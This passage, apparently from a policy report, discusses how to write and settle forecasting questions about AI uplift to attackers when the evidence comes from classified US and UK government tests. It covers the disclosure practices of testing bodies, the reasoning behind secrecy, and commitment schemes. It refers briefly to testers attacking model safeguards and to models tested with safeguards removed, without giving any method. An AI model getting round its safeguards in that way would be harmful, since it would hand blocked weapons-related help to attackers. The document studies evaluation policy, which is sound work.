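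Samotin and her co-authors asked interviewees who should own a future platform. Ten chose the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and eight chose the National Intelligence Council, mainly because both can work across agencies. The researchers preferred the Office because the council had already given up the ICPM. But the council is part of the Office, so naming one to take over from the other would give little protection against a cut to the whole organisation.

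Once a year, the organisers should ask the resolver to confirm in writing that she still has access and is willing to decide the answer. If she says no, the successor can take over while she is still available to explain the evidence. Without this check, the organisers may not learn that she is unable or unwilling to decide the answer until the question closes.

### When the resolver disappears

The question should also state what happens if nobody rules. For example, if the resolver has not decided within 90 days of the closing date, the file could pass to the successor, who would have another 90 days. If the successor cannot decide either, the question would be void.

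Defaulting to "no" when no resolver remains would be simpler, but it would change the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the laboratory will make the agent and a 61 percent chance that a resolver will still be there to confirm it. With that default, the probability of a "yes" resolution is 0.30 × 0.61, or about 18 percent, so forecasting 18 percent gives her the best expected score. If the question is voided instead, her best forecast is still 30 percent.

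Voiding a question when its resolver disappears works only if the disappearance has nothing to do with the answer. An agency might disband its Country Z team because the team has concluded that there is no nerve agent. Voiding the question would then remove a probable "no" from the record and bias it. A team that is about to close should write down its current evidence and pass the question on instead of cancelling it.

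If the organisers keep the forecasts from a voided question, a researcher could still score them if the facts come out in, say, 2035, long after the platform has closed.

### An archive that later officials can open

The organisers have to keep the resolver's record of her evidence and reasons, along with the forecasts and their dates. They should also keep the question's exact wording, every change to it, and a list of where the original evidence is held. They can protect the forecasters by replacing their names with codes.

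RAND's archive covers part of this for public questions. RAND counted 183,752 written explanations from forecasters, but its description of what it preserved mentions only the rankings, answers and crowd forecasts. A reader who disagrees with a ruling about a public event can check the news, but for a classified question, the reasons on file may be the only evidence she can find.

Storing the file is easier than ensuring someone can open it. In 2035 a new official may have a top secret clearance but no need to know about a question from an office that no longer exists. The organisers could avoid this by giving a records office the power to grant access, and by stating in the file that reviewing the ruling is a valid need to know. They would also need an index so that the official knows the file exists. The index should be classified too if the questions reveal what an agency was worried about.

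Questions that close sooner would reduce the need for these arrangements. One of the officials Samotin and her co-authors interviewed wanted short-term questions so that analysts could see results quickly. For Country Z, the organisers could ask three questions in January 2027, with deadlines at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. If the responsible office closed in mid-2029 without a successor, they would lose the third answer but still have the first two.

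## What governments publish about their classified tests of AI uplift

The official best placed to resolve a forecasting question about AI uplift would probably work in one of a few government offices in Washington or London that test how much new AI models could help attackers. Those offices publish detailed results for some tests and nothing for others. Classification explains only part of the difference, because agencies also keep unclassified results confidential under their agreements with AI companies.

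### The US testing centre

The main civilian tester in the United States is a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

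NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not list nuclear weapons. The centre also works with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies on their evaluations, which may be classified.

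Developers take part voluntarily. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the terms of the centre's memoranda with its partners, including leading AI companies. These gave the centre access to models before and after release, and permission to attack the models' safeguards without breaking the terms of service. In return, the memoranda provided for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", so that companies could improve their safeguards. Results can therefore stay hidden even if none of the testers had a security clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

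In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all five major US developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. This matters for measuring uplift, because when a model refuses to answer, testers learn how good its safeguards are but not how much it could help someone who got past them.

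The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". That phrase shows that classified tests are allowed, but not whether one has taken place or on which model. A test on a classified computer would not necessarily produce a classified result.

### Nuclear testing and the TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to coordinate tests across government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it covers subjects including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, and cybersecurity. The first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 staff from more than ten agencies were taking part.

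According to the March presentation, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass its findings to the government's national security community "for use in their mission space". The public learns which agencies belong to the taskforce and which subjects they cover, but NIST's descriptions of it don't name any models tested for nuclear risks or include any results.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has also worked directly with Anthropic. In August 2025 the company announced that the NNSA had been assessing its models for nuclear proliferation risks since the previous year. Together they had built a filter that correctly separated worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones 96 percent of the time in early tests. The announcement did not include a figure for how much an unfiltered model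 would help someone trying to build a weapon.

### The NSA's classified cyber benchmark

The clearest case of a classified test concerns cyber-attacks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order's section on testing does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

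Under the order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the officials decide what to share. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that even a model's own developers might not learn its result if they lack clearances.

The rules of the programme are hidden too. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details remained confidential. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that, as of 10 September, the White House had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official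 says*). So an outsider may not know the threshold, the models tested or the results.

### Who may publish in Washington

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the civilian centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They also had it remove the May announcement of the three new agreements from its website. The centre kept testing models internally.

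The US centre for AI safety has published assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, since the June instruction, according to NIST's list of its publications. The list has no comparable assessment of an American model since December 2024, when the US and UK institutes jointly published their tests of OpenAI's o1. An Associated Press article in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too broad in reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

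This pattern follows the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as appropriate, but had no matching instruction for American ones. When the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were behind American ones, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said this showed that "American AI dominates". The tests the US government publishes are therefore probably a biased sample of all its tests, even if each one is accurate.

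The centre's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Its director served four days in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and the president's science adviser. A question that named the centre's director as its resolver in early April would have had three different resolvers within the year.

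### The UK institute's cyber and biology results

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much larger than the American centre. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's. UK AISI also publishes far more about named models, at least on cyber-attacks.

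In the first half of 2026, the institute published separate evaluations of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It called GPT-5.5 "one of the strongest models we have tested on our cyber tasks" and reported that it was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The published evaluations include the model's name, the kind of test and a rough comparison with other models.

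Some findings include figures. In July, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable model that anyone could download, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Staff compared it with earlier closed models on short tasks that each test one skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a longer attack by itself. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on the short tasks and one from November on the ranges, which explains the two ends of the estimate.

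The institute also tests for biological and chemical risks, but its published results on these are less specific. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brought together two years of tests. According to the news service MLex, the institute had tested more than 30 models and found that they "far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology". This finding describes the models as a group, and it concerns what they know rather than uplift. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only other sources.

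The institute's posts show the same contrast in 2026. Its cyber posts are often about a particular general-purpose model. Its two chemistry and biology posts that October were about specialised biological tools. One was about whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers, and the other was about whether removing dangerous data before training makes an open protein model safer. Neither rated how useful a named chatbot would be to someone making a weapon.

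The institutes have published biology results for named models before. Their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in November and December 2024, included both biology and cyber tasks. Those models were much weaker, so publishing their scores revealed less.

The table shows the most specific information that each body or programme has made public.

| Body or programme | Help to attackers it tests for | Classified? | What became public |
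|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US models | Cyber, biological, chemical | Its own evaluations are unclassified, and the agreements allow classified testing | That more than 40 evaluations took place by May 2026 (a total that may include Chinese models), and the method in outline; no separate assessment of a US model since 2024 |
| CAISI, Chinese models | Mainly cyber in the published findings | No | Model, method, qualitative findings and numbers |
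| TRAINS taskforce | Nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical, cyber | Not stated | Subjects and member agencies; no models or results |
| NNSA with Anthropic | Nuclear | Presumably, at least in part | That tests took place, the developer, and a number for the filter; no number for uplift |
| NSA benchmark under the June order | Cyber | Yes | That the programme exists; no threshold, participants or results |
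| UK AISI, cyber | Cyber | Not stated, but many results are public | Model, method, qualitative findings and numbers |
| UK AISI, chemistry and biology | Biological, chemical | Not stated | Method in outline and findings for models as a group; no full assessment of a named model in 2026 |

### What the companies' statements reveal

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing each model's abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. In a card, developers can disclose a government test that the government has not announced.

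In July, Transformer examined OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable. Both cards listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found but none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers were more skilled. That may be right, but CAISI may also have found weaknesses and reported them confidentially. A reader of the cards cannot tell whether an agency found nothing, kept its findings private or ran no test.

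A vulnerability is also weak evidence about uplift. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, users could get answers the company meant to block, but those answers might be no better than what they could find in a library.

Companies' announcements of their agreements are even vaguer. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the company's agreements would "advance the science of AI testing and evaluation" and help mitigate national security risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Her statement was about future work, so it does not show that the government had tested any Microsoft model for uplift.

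Official wording needs the same care, because similar phrases can support quite different conclusions:

- "Completed more than 40 such evaluations" means that tests happened, on models that the reader can't identify.
- "One of the strongest models we have tested" ranks a named model without giving its score.
- "Trails the frontier by 4 to 7 months" is a measurement, though only of cyber tasks, and it compares models with one another instead of with what an attacker could do unaided.

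Government decisions can be misleading evidence of a secret test result. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, apparently days after CAISI had tested at least one of them. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have mattered little. An outsider who inferred from the controls that the test had found something alarming could easily be wrong.

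### Why agencies withhold results

One reason to keep results secret is that they could help an attacker. A detailed report on a biological test would show which steps a model explained well and which it got wrong, and an attacker could use that to decide when to rely on the model. Even a bare ranking would show which model to use. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

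Governments seem to accept that risk for cyber-attacks. NIST described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. An attacker could use that assessment to choose a model, but defenders who know what attackers' tools can do can also repair software sooner. Private firms run similar tests, so withholding government results would hide less. Biological weapons usually have no equivalent of a quick software patch. These reasons are inferred, because the agencies have not fully explained why they treat the two areas differently.

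Another reason for secrecy is that results reveal what the government knows. Hickok accepted that classifying the NSA's benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Similarly, testers need to know the right answers to grade a model on a secret weapons programme, so publishing the questions or the marked answers would reveal some of what they know.

This argument for secrecy is stronger for the test questions than for the scores. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave results from 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with other federal agencies and universities. The best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Readers could compare the models without seeing the private questions. Hickok also objected that the June order did not require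 an unclassified summary to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The government could provide such a summary and still keep the questions secret.

Publishing only some results also has a drawback, because readers can infer something about a result from an agency's silence, just as they can from a voided question. If an agency publishes most of its reassuring results and few of its alarming ones, readers will take its silence as bad news. To keep its silence from revealing anything, the agency has to withhold good news as often as bad. That may be why officials sometimes decline to discuss even harmless results, though none of the testing bodies has given this as its reason.

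The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a separate rule for nuclear weapons information. Information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, without an official having to classify it first. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In principle, the rule covers information that a private person works out without access to government secrets. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so the courts never settled what the rule covers. On a broad reading, an AI model trained only on public text could produce Restricted Data in an answer to a user.

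An uncleared employee at an AI company usually can't tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and a cleared official who confirms it may be disclosing a secret, so cleared people have to do the grading. This problem hardly arises with ordinary cyber tests. An overall score might contain no weapons data, and the Energy Department could presumably approve its release, but it would have to decide deliberately to do so.

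Commercial promises and politics explain some of the remaining secrecy. The June order provides for nondisclosure rules and protection of companies' intellectual property. The Wall Street Journal's sources described the halt to CAISI's publications as partly a contest over which officials would control testing. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but there is no public evidence that it has.

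### Results that came out later

Governments sometimes publish test results they had kept secret. When UK AISI estimated GLM-5.2's cyber gap in July 2026, it also disclosed that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Those figures came from internal evaluations, so the public learned them 10 to 18 months after the models' release. The Trends Report was a larger release of the same kind and drew on tests that began in November 2023.

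Companies sometimes publish before governments do. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described how the British and American institutes had helped them find and fix weaknesses in their systems. UK AISI welcomed the posts and added that the companies had given it access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A developer usually has a reason to disclose a weakness it has fixed, because doing so reflects well on it, but it has less reason to disclose a high uplift score that it can't fix. All these later releases concerned cyber tests, safeguards or broad trends, and none was a classified result on biological or nuclear uplift.

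Official information can also disappear, though a press release service kept a copy of the May 2026 announcement that NIST took down.

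## Writing and settling an uplift question that depends on a classified test

Agencies publish so little about uplift that a forecaster may want to ask directly whether a classified government test, completed by a given date, found that a named class of AI model gives novices substantial uplift. Novices here are people without training in biology, and the fear is that a chatbot could guide them through laboratory work that used to need an expert. In the worked example below, an invented US body called the Testing Office runs the trial and classifies its report.

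### Why the ICPM's method transfers poorly

The ICPM's rule, which relied on the press or on two independent reports, suits a coup or a battle because many people witness such events. Only the Testing Office observes its trial directly, so a second report from another agency would take its figures from the first and would not be independent.

That witness also decides what counts as substantial uplift. Suppose 10 percent of novices finish the laboratory tasks with the internet alone and 18 percent finish with an AI model. An office that defined substantial uplift as a doubling would report none, while one that defined it as a gain of five percentage points would report some. The agencies in Stastny and Lehner's study could edit a question's definitions, but the market's administrators decided the answers from the available reporting.

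The ICPM's fallback options are weaker here too. Outside experts would be hard to find because the people who understand a classified trial best probably designed it. Voiding questions was rare in the ICPM study but is more likely with a trial, which can start late, lose its funding or change its tasks halfway through.

A question about an uplift trial is in one respect easier to settle than one about a civil war, because the trial produces a count of people who finished a task. If the writer defines the threshold using that count, a reader of the report has little to interpret.

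### How organisers have settled uplift questions so far

The best-documented case comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of that year, a model that scored "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk before safeguards. OpenAI scored its own models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework.

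In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework, and the new version narrowed the CBRN category to biological and chemical risk. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists it as a yes in the final results, explaining that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition of "High", which included helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat.

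The change affected forecasters' scores. The median forecast of 30 percent gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolves yes and no score if the organisers void it. A similar question about persuasion stayed unresolved because OpenAI had dropped that category.

The organisers' accounts also differ on the starting scores. The May update gave OpenAI's o1-preview model Low for CBRN risk and Medium for cybersecurity, while Epoch AI gave it Medium for CBRN risk and Low for cybersecurity. Epoch AI must be right about cybersecurity, because the survey question was whether that score would reach Medium. Anyone who believed the May update would have thought the CBRN score had to rise two levels instead of one.

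The Metaculus copies of the questions drew far fewer forecasters. *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* had eight and resolved yes.

A yes to the CBRN question showed that OpenAI had applied a label, which is weaker evidence of uplift than a measurement because the company can apply the label as a precaution. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card that it was "treating" the model as High in biology and chemistry. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists a 2026 model that kept the High label although its biological uplift was only "modest".

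Another group of forecasters predicted the outcome of an actual uplift trial. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the share of each group that would finish all three tasks:

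| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double novices' success, but the trial found no significant difference. Nobody argued about how to settle the forecasts, because the trial's organisers published each group's success rate. The same forecasters later gave a median forecast of 7 percent success for the AI group in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

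By contrast, forecasters have underestimated what models know. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 68 participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A year later, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they beat every human expert's score on its knowledge tests. A question tied to such tests is easy to settle, but a novice with excellent advice can still fail at the lab work.

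Even among studies of novices, uplift depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covered work done on a computer, found that AI could bring people with little training up to expert level or beyond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes large gains in information but low, uncertain gains across the whole process of making a weapon. A question about uplift is therefore too vague unless the writer names the stage.

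Two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, come closer to the classified case. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is about people with a high-school education and closes at the end of 2029. It resolves yes if any one of five events occurs, including an explicit statement by the British or American testing institute, a government-contracted exercise that demonstrates the uplift, or a new regulation that cites the risk. The market once stood at 70 percent on very little trading.

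Listing many events like this raises the probability of a yes. If five independent events each had a 15 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56 percent. Officials could also cite the risk in a regulation as a precaution, and the question would resolve yes even if nobody had measured uplift. The contracted exercise has the reverse problem, because it could happen in secret and the resolver might never hear of it.

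The question *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, which closes at the end of 2026, can resolve yes based on a company's internal experiments with an unreleased model. Those experiments are the right evidence to count, but the question's wording doesn't ensure that the resolver will see the results.

### Defining the finding

All three versions of the worked question need the same definition of what the trial found, and the writer should fix it before the trial starts:

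> The **finding** is that the Testing Office's final report on a randomised trial that ended between 1 February and 31 December 2027 shows that the share of novices who finished all the set laboratory tasks was at least twice as high with a listed model as with the internet and no AI model, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio lies entirely above 1. A **listed model** is any general-purpose language model that its developer released to the public before 1 July 2027, tested with its safeguards on or off. A **novice** is an adult with no degree in a biological science and no paid experience in a biology laboratory.

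The confidence interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, is included because small trials are noisy. Active Site's percentages correspond to roughly five successes among 76 people and four among 77. If novices had a 6 percent chance of success with or without AI, a trial with 76 people in each group would still show at least twice as many successes in the AI group about one time in five, by chance. A question with only the doubling rule would then resolve yes.

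The stricter rule is more likely to miss a real effect. If AI really raised the success rate from 6 to 12 percent, a trial of that size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The Testing Office would need around 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. Forecasters must therefore consider the size of the trial as well as the abilities of the models, and the organisers should publish the planned size if the Testing Office lets them.

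The difficulty of the tasks also matters. If 60 percent of people can finish them with the internet alone, AI access cannot double the success rate. The question writer could treat a trial as unusable if more than half of the comparison group succeeds. A rise from 1 to 2 percent is a doubling but may worry nobody, so the question could sensibly also require a minimum gap in percentage points.

### Version (a): an official statement

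> Will the Testing Office or its parent department publish a statement on its own website, between 1 February 2027 and 30 June 2028, reporting the finding defined above? The question resolves YES if the figures in the statement, or its description of them, meet the definition, and NO otherwise. Leaks, system cards and news reports that quote unnamed officials do not count. The organisers will record separately whether the Testing Office published a negative finding or nothing.

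Anyone can forecast this version and check the answer, but the answer depends on both what the trial found and whether officials chose to publish it.

Suppose everyone knows that the trial took place, the chance that it found substantial uplift is 40 percent, and the Testing Office publishes 25 percent of its positive findings and 60 percent of its negative ones. These figures are invented. The forecasts for a repeat of Active Site's trial would suggest a much lower starting chance than 40 percent for laboratory work.

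The chance that the question resolves YES is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent. An official who had read a positive report should forecast only 25 percent. As with any proxy question, converting the crowd's forecast back into the probability of a positive finding depends on the assumed rates. Dividing 10 by 25 gives the true 40 percent, but a reader who wrongly assumes that the Testing Office publishes 15 percent of positive findings gets 67 percent.

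### What silence means

Published negative findings account for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent of cases. In the remaining 54 percent, the Testing Office publishes nothing. That silence can come about in two ways:

- The trial found uplift and the Testing Office withheld it: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.
- The trial found no uplift and the Testing Office withheld that: 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24.

Silence raises the chance of a positive finding from 40 percent to 56 percent (0.30 / 0.54), but version (a) still resolves NO. A reader who sees only the resolution, and not whether it came from a statement or from silence, should lower her estimate to 33 percent (0.30 / 0.90). The organisers should therefore record which of the two led to each NO.

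Silence points towards uplift only if the agency withholds positive findings more often than negative ones. With the same 40 percent starting chance, other disclosure rates give different results:

| Positive findings published | Negative findings published | Chance that version (a) resolves YES | Chance of silence | Chance of a positive finding after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 44% | 86% |
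| 25% | 60% | 10% | 54% | 56% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% | 92% | 41% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 25% | 24% | 61% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% | 58% | 7% |

If an agency publishes almost nothing, its silence tells forecasters little about the result, as the third row shows. In the last two rows silence is reassuring, because the agency is more likely to publish if it finds uplift than if it doesn't. An agency might behave that way if it saw its job as warning the public, or if its budget depended on finding dangers.

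Researchers outside government may also publish alarming results more readily. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* justified publishing its positive result by arguing that hiding it would obscure a fast-changing risk and slow the development of safeguards. A journal might also be less interested in a trial that found no effect. If a university team is known to have finished a trial but publishes nothing, that is then mild evidence that AI did not help.

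Nobody has measured these rates for classified uplift trials, and guesses about them can easily be wrong. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks, and Epoch AI concluded that they had overestimated its incentive to do so. If an analyst thinks the rates are as likely to be 25 and 60 percent as 60 and 25, silence should leave her estimate at 40 percent.

She also has to be sure that the trial took place. If there is a 50 percent chance that it did, the chance of a positive finding starts at 20 percent. The probability of silence is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54, or 0.77, and after silence the chance of a positive finding falls only to 0.15 / 0.77, or 19 percent. She learns almost nothing about uplift from the silence, though it lowers the chance that the trial took place.

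Time matters in a similar way, because agencies can publish late, as the British institute did with some cyber results. If the Testing Office has published only half of its eventual statements by the closing date, silence on that day raises the chance of a positive finding only to 45 percent. Waiting longer to close the question makes silence more informative but delays everyone's scores.

### Version (b): a cleared panel with three answers

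> Three officials, whose posts the organisers name before the question opens, will read the Testing Office's final report. On 31 March 2028 they will publish one answer, without reasons. It will be YES if at least two of them agree that the report contains the finding defined above, and NO if at least two agree that it does not. It will be CANNOT SAY if no trial ended in time, if the report lacks the necessary figures, if more than half of the comparison group succeeded, or if the officials cannot agree.

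This version of the question is about the finding itself, so a forecast of 40 percent is a 40 percent chance of that finding, assuming the answer is not CANNOT SAY, which voids the question. People without clearances can forecast and learn how accurate they were. The panel, the Testing Office's staff and anyone else who has seen the result must not forecast.

A 2025 survey of forecasters about faster AI progress used a similar idea without convening a panel. One outcome depended on how a theoretical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of different models, according to *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. That works for a hypothetical judgment, but settling a question about a classified report requires real people who can read it.

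The main obstacle is getting permission to publish the answer, because even a one-word YES discloses a classified finding. An official with the authority to release that finding has to agree in advance that the panel may publish any of the three answers. If the official can wait for the result and then block it, CANNOT SAY is no longer neutral, because it may mean that the official blocked a YES or a NO.

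Suppose the trial has a 40 percent chance of finding uplift, one report in ten lacks a figure the panel needs regardless of what the trial found, and the official blocks half of the YES answers. The panel then publishes CANNOT SAY in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 28 percent of cases. Out of 100 cases, 28 would end in CANNOT SAY and the trial would have found uplift in about 22 of them, so a CANNOT SAY implies a 79 percent chance of uplift. The public would learn nearly as much as from a YES, but the forecasters would get no scores.

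Officials might agree in advance if the question covers a large class of models, because an attacker could not learn from a YES about any of 15 listed models which one to use, but could from a YES about Model M alone. A question about the larger class is less useful to anyone deciding whether to restrict a particular model, and it is more likely to resolve YES because the trial has more chances to find an effect.

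Three officials reading the report still cannot catch a fault in the trial. If some people in the comparison group secretly used a chatbot on their phones, the report will understate the uplift and all three officials will correctly publish NO. The panel is therefore a noisy way to settle whether AI helps novices, although it may be almost perfect at settling what the report contains.

Panel members should not forecast either. Eli Lifland, who decided the answers and chose the scoring method for the 2025 survey, kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity avoids the embarrassment of a judge ranking high on a leaderboard he scored, but it would not be enough in a classified case, because the judge has read the answer.

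### Version (c): a sealed answer

> By 31 March 2028 the panel described in version (b) will decide on YES, NO or CANNOT SAY. On that day it will publish a cryptographic commitment to the answer, but not the answer. When the government declassifies the finding, the panel or its successor will publish the answer and the random value needed to check it, and the organisers will score all forecasts. If nobody has opened the commitment by 31 December 2042, the question is void.

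A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left with the public. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. Anyone can quickly compute the string from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same string.

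The panel would proceed in five steps:

1. It writes the answer in a fixed form that includes the question's number, such as "Question 17: YES".
2. A computer generates a long random value, for example 256 random bits, which is about 77 decimal digits.
3. The panel joins the random value and the answer into one text and computes its hash.
4. It publishes the hash and the date, and locks the answer and the random value in the classified file.
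5. After declassification it publishes both. Anyone can join them in the same way, compute the hash and compare it with the one from 2028.

If the strings match, the panel has not changed its answer. To switch from YES to NO, it would have had to find a second random value that produced the same hash with the new answer, which is far beyond any computer.

The random value is necessary because there are only three possible answers. Without it, a reader could compute the hashes of "Question 17: YES", "Question 17: NO" and "Question 17: CANNOT SAY" and see which one matched the hash the panel had published, even though a hash is hard to reverse.

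The random value has to be long. A six-digit number gives only three million combinations of number and answer, which a laptop can try in seconds, while 256 random bits give about 10⁷⁷ possible values for each answer, too many to try. The value also has to be truly random, because someone might guess a date or a report number, and it has to be new for each question. If the panel used the same value for questions 17 and 18 and then opened question 17, any reader could find the answer to question 18 in three attempts.

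The panel should publish a commitment on the planned day even if no trial took place, because otherwise publishing a hash would reveal that the Testing Office had finished a trial. If there was no trial, the sealed answer is CANNOT SAY.

Commitments can also help when a witness sets her own threshold. Before a trial with novices begins, the Testing Office could seal its plan, including the tasks, the number of people and the definition of substantial uplift. When it opened the plan years later, readers could check whether the final report had followed it. The commitment would also need a random value, since a short plan in a standard format might be easy to guess.

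A matching hash shows only that the answer is the one the panel sealed in 2028, not that it was true. If the panel lost the random value, nobody could verify the answer, so two offices should each keep a copy. A smaller risk is that researchers might find weaknesses in the hash function over 15 years, as they did with older functions such as MD5, where they found ways to make different texts share a hash. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing hashes from two unrelated functions.

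The larger difficulty is that officials decide when to open the sealed commitment. If it had a 10 percent chance of being declassified each year, it would still have a 35 percent chance of being sealed after ten years.

Selective opening would also bias the scores, as selective voiding does. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of uplift is 40 percent and expects officials to eventually open 25 percent of positive findings and 60 percent of negative ones. The forecaster should then expect only 22 percent (0.10 / 0.46) of the scored answers to be positive, and would do best to enter 22 percent. Opening every answer on the same fixed date would remove that incentive, but few officials could promise in 2028 what a government will release in 2042.

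No published account describes a government sealing the answer to a forecasting question in this way, so any claim about how well it would work is an inference from the mathematics.

### Comparing the versions

| | (a) Official statement | (b) Cleared panel | (c) Sealed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a forecast measures | The finding and the decision to publish it | The finding | The finding, if the decision to open does not depend on it |
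| Who can forecast | Anyone, although insiders have an unfair advantage | Anyone who has not seen the result | Anyone who has not seen the result |
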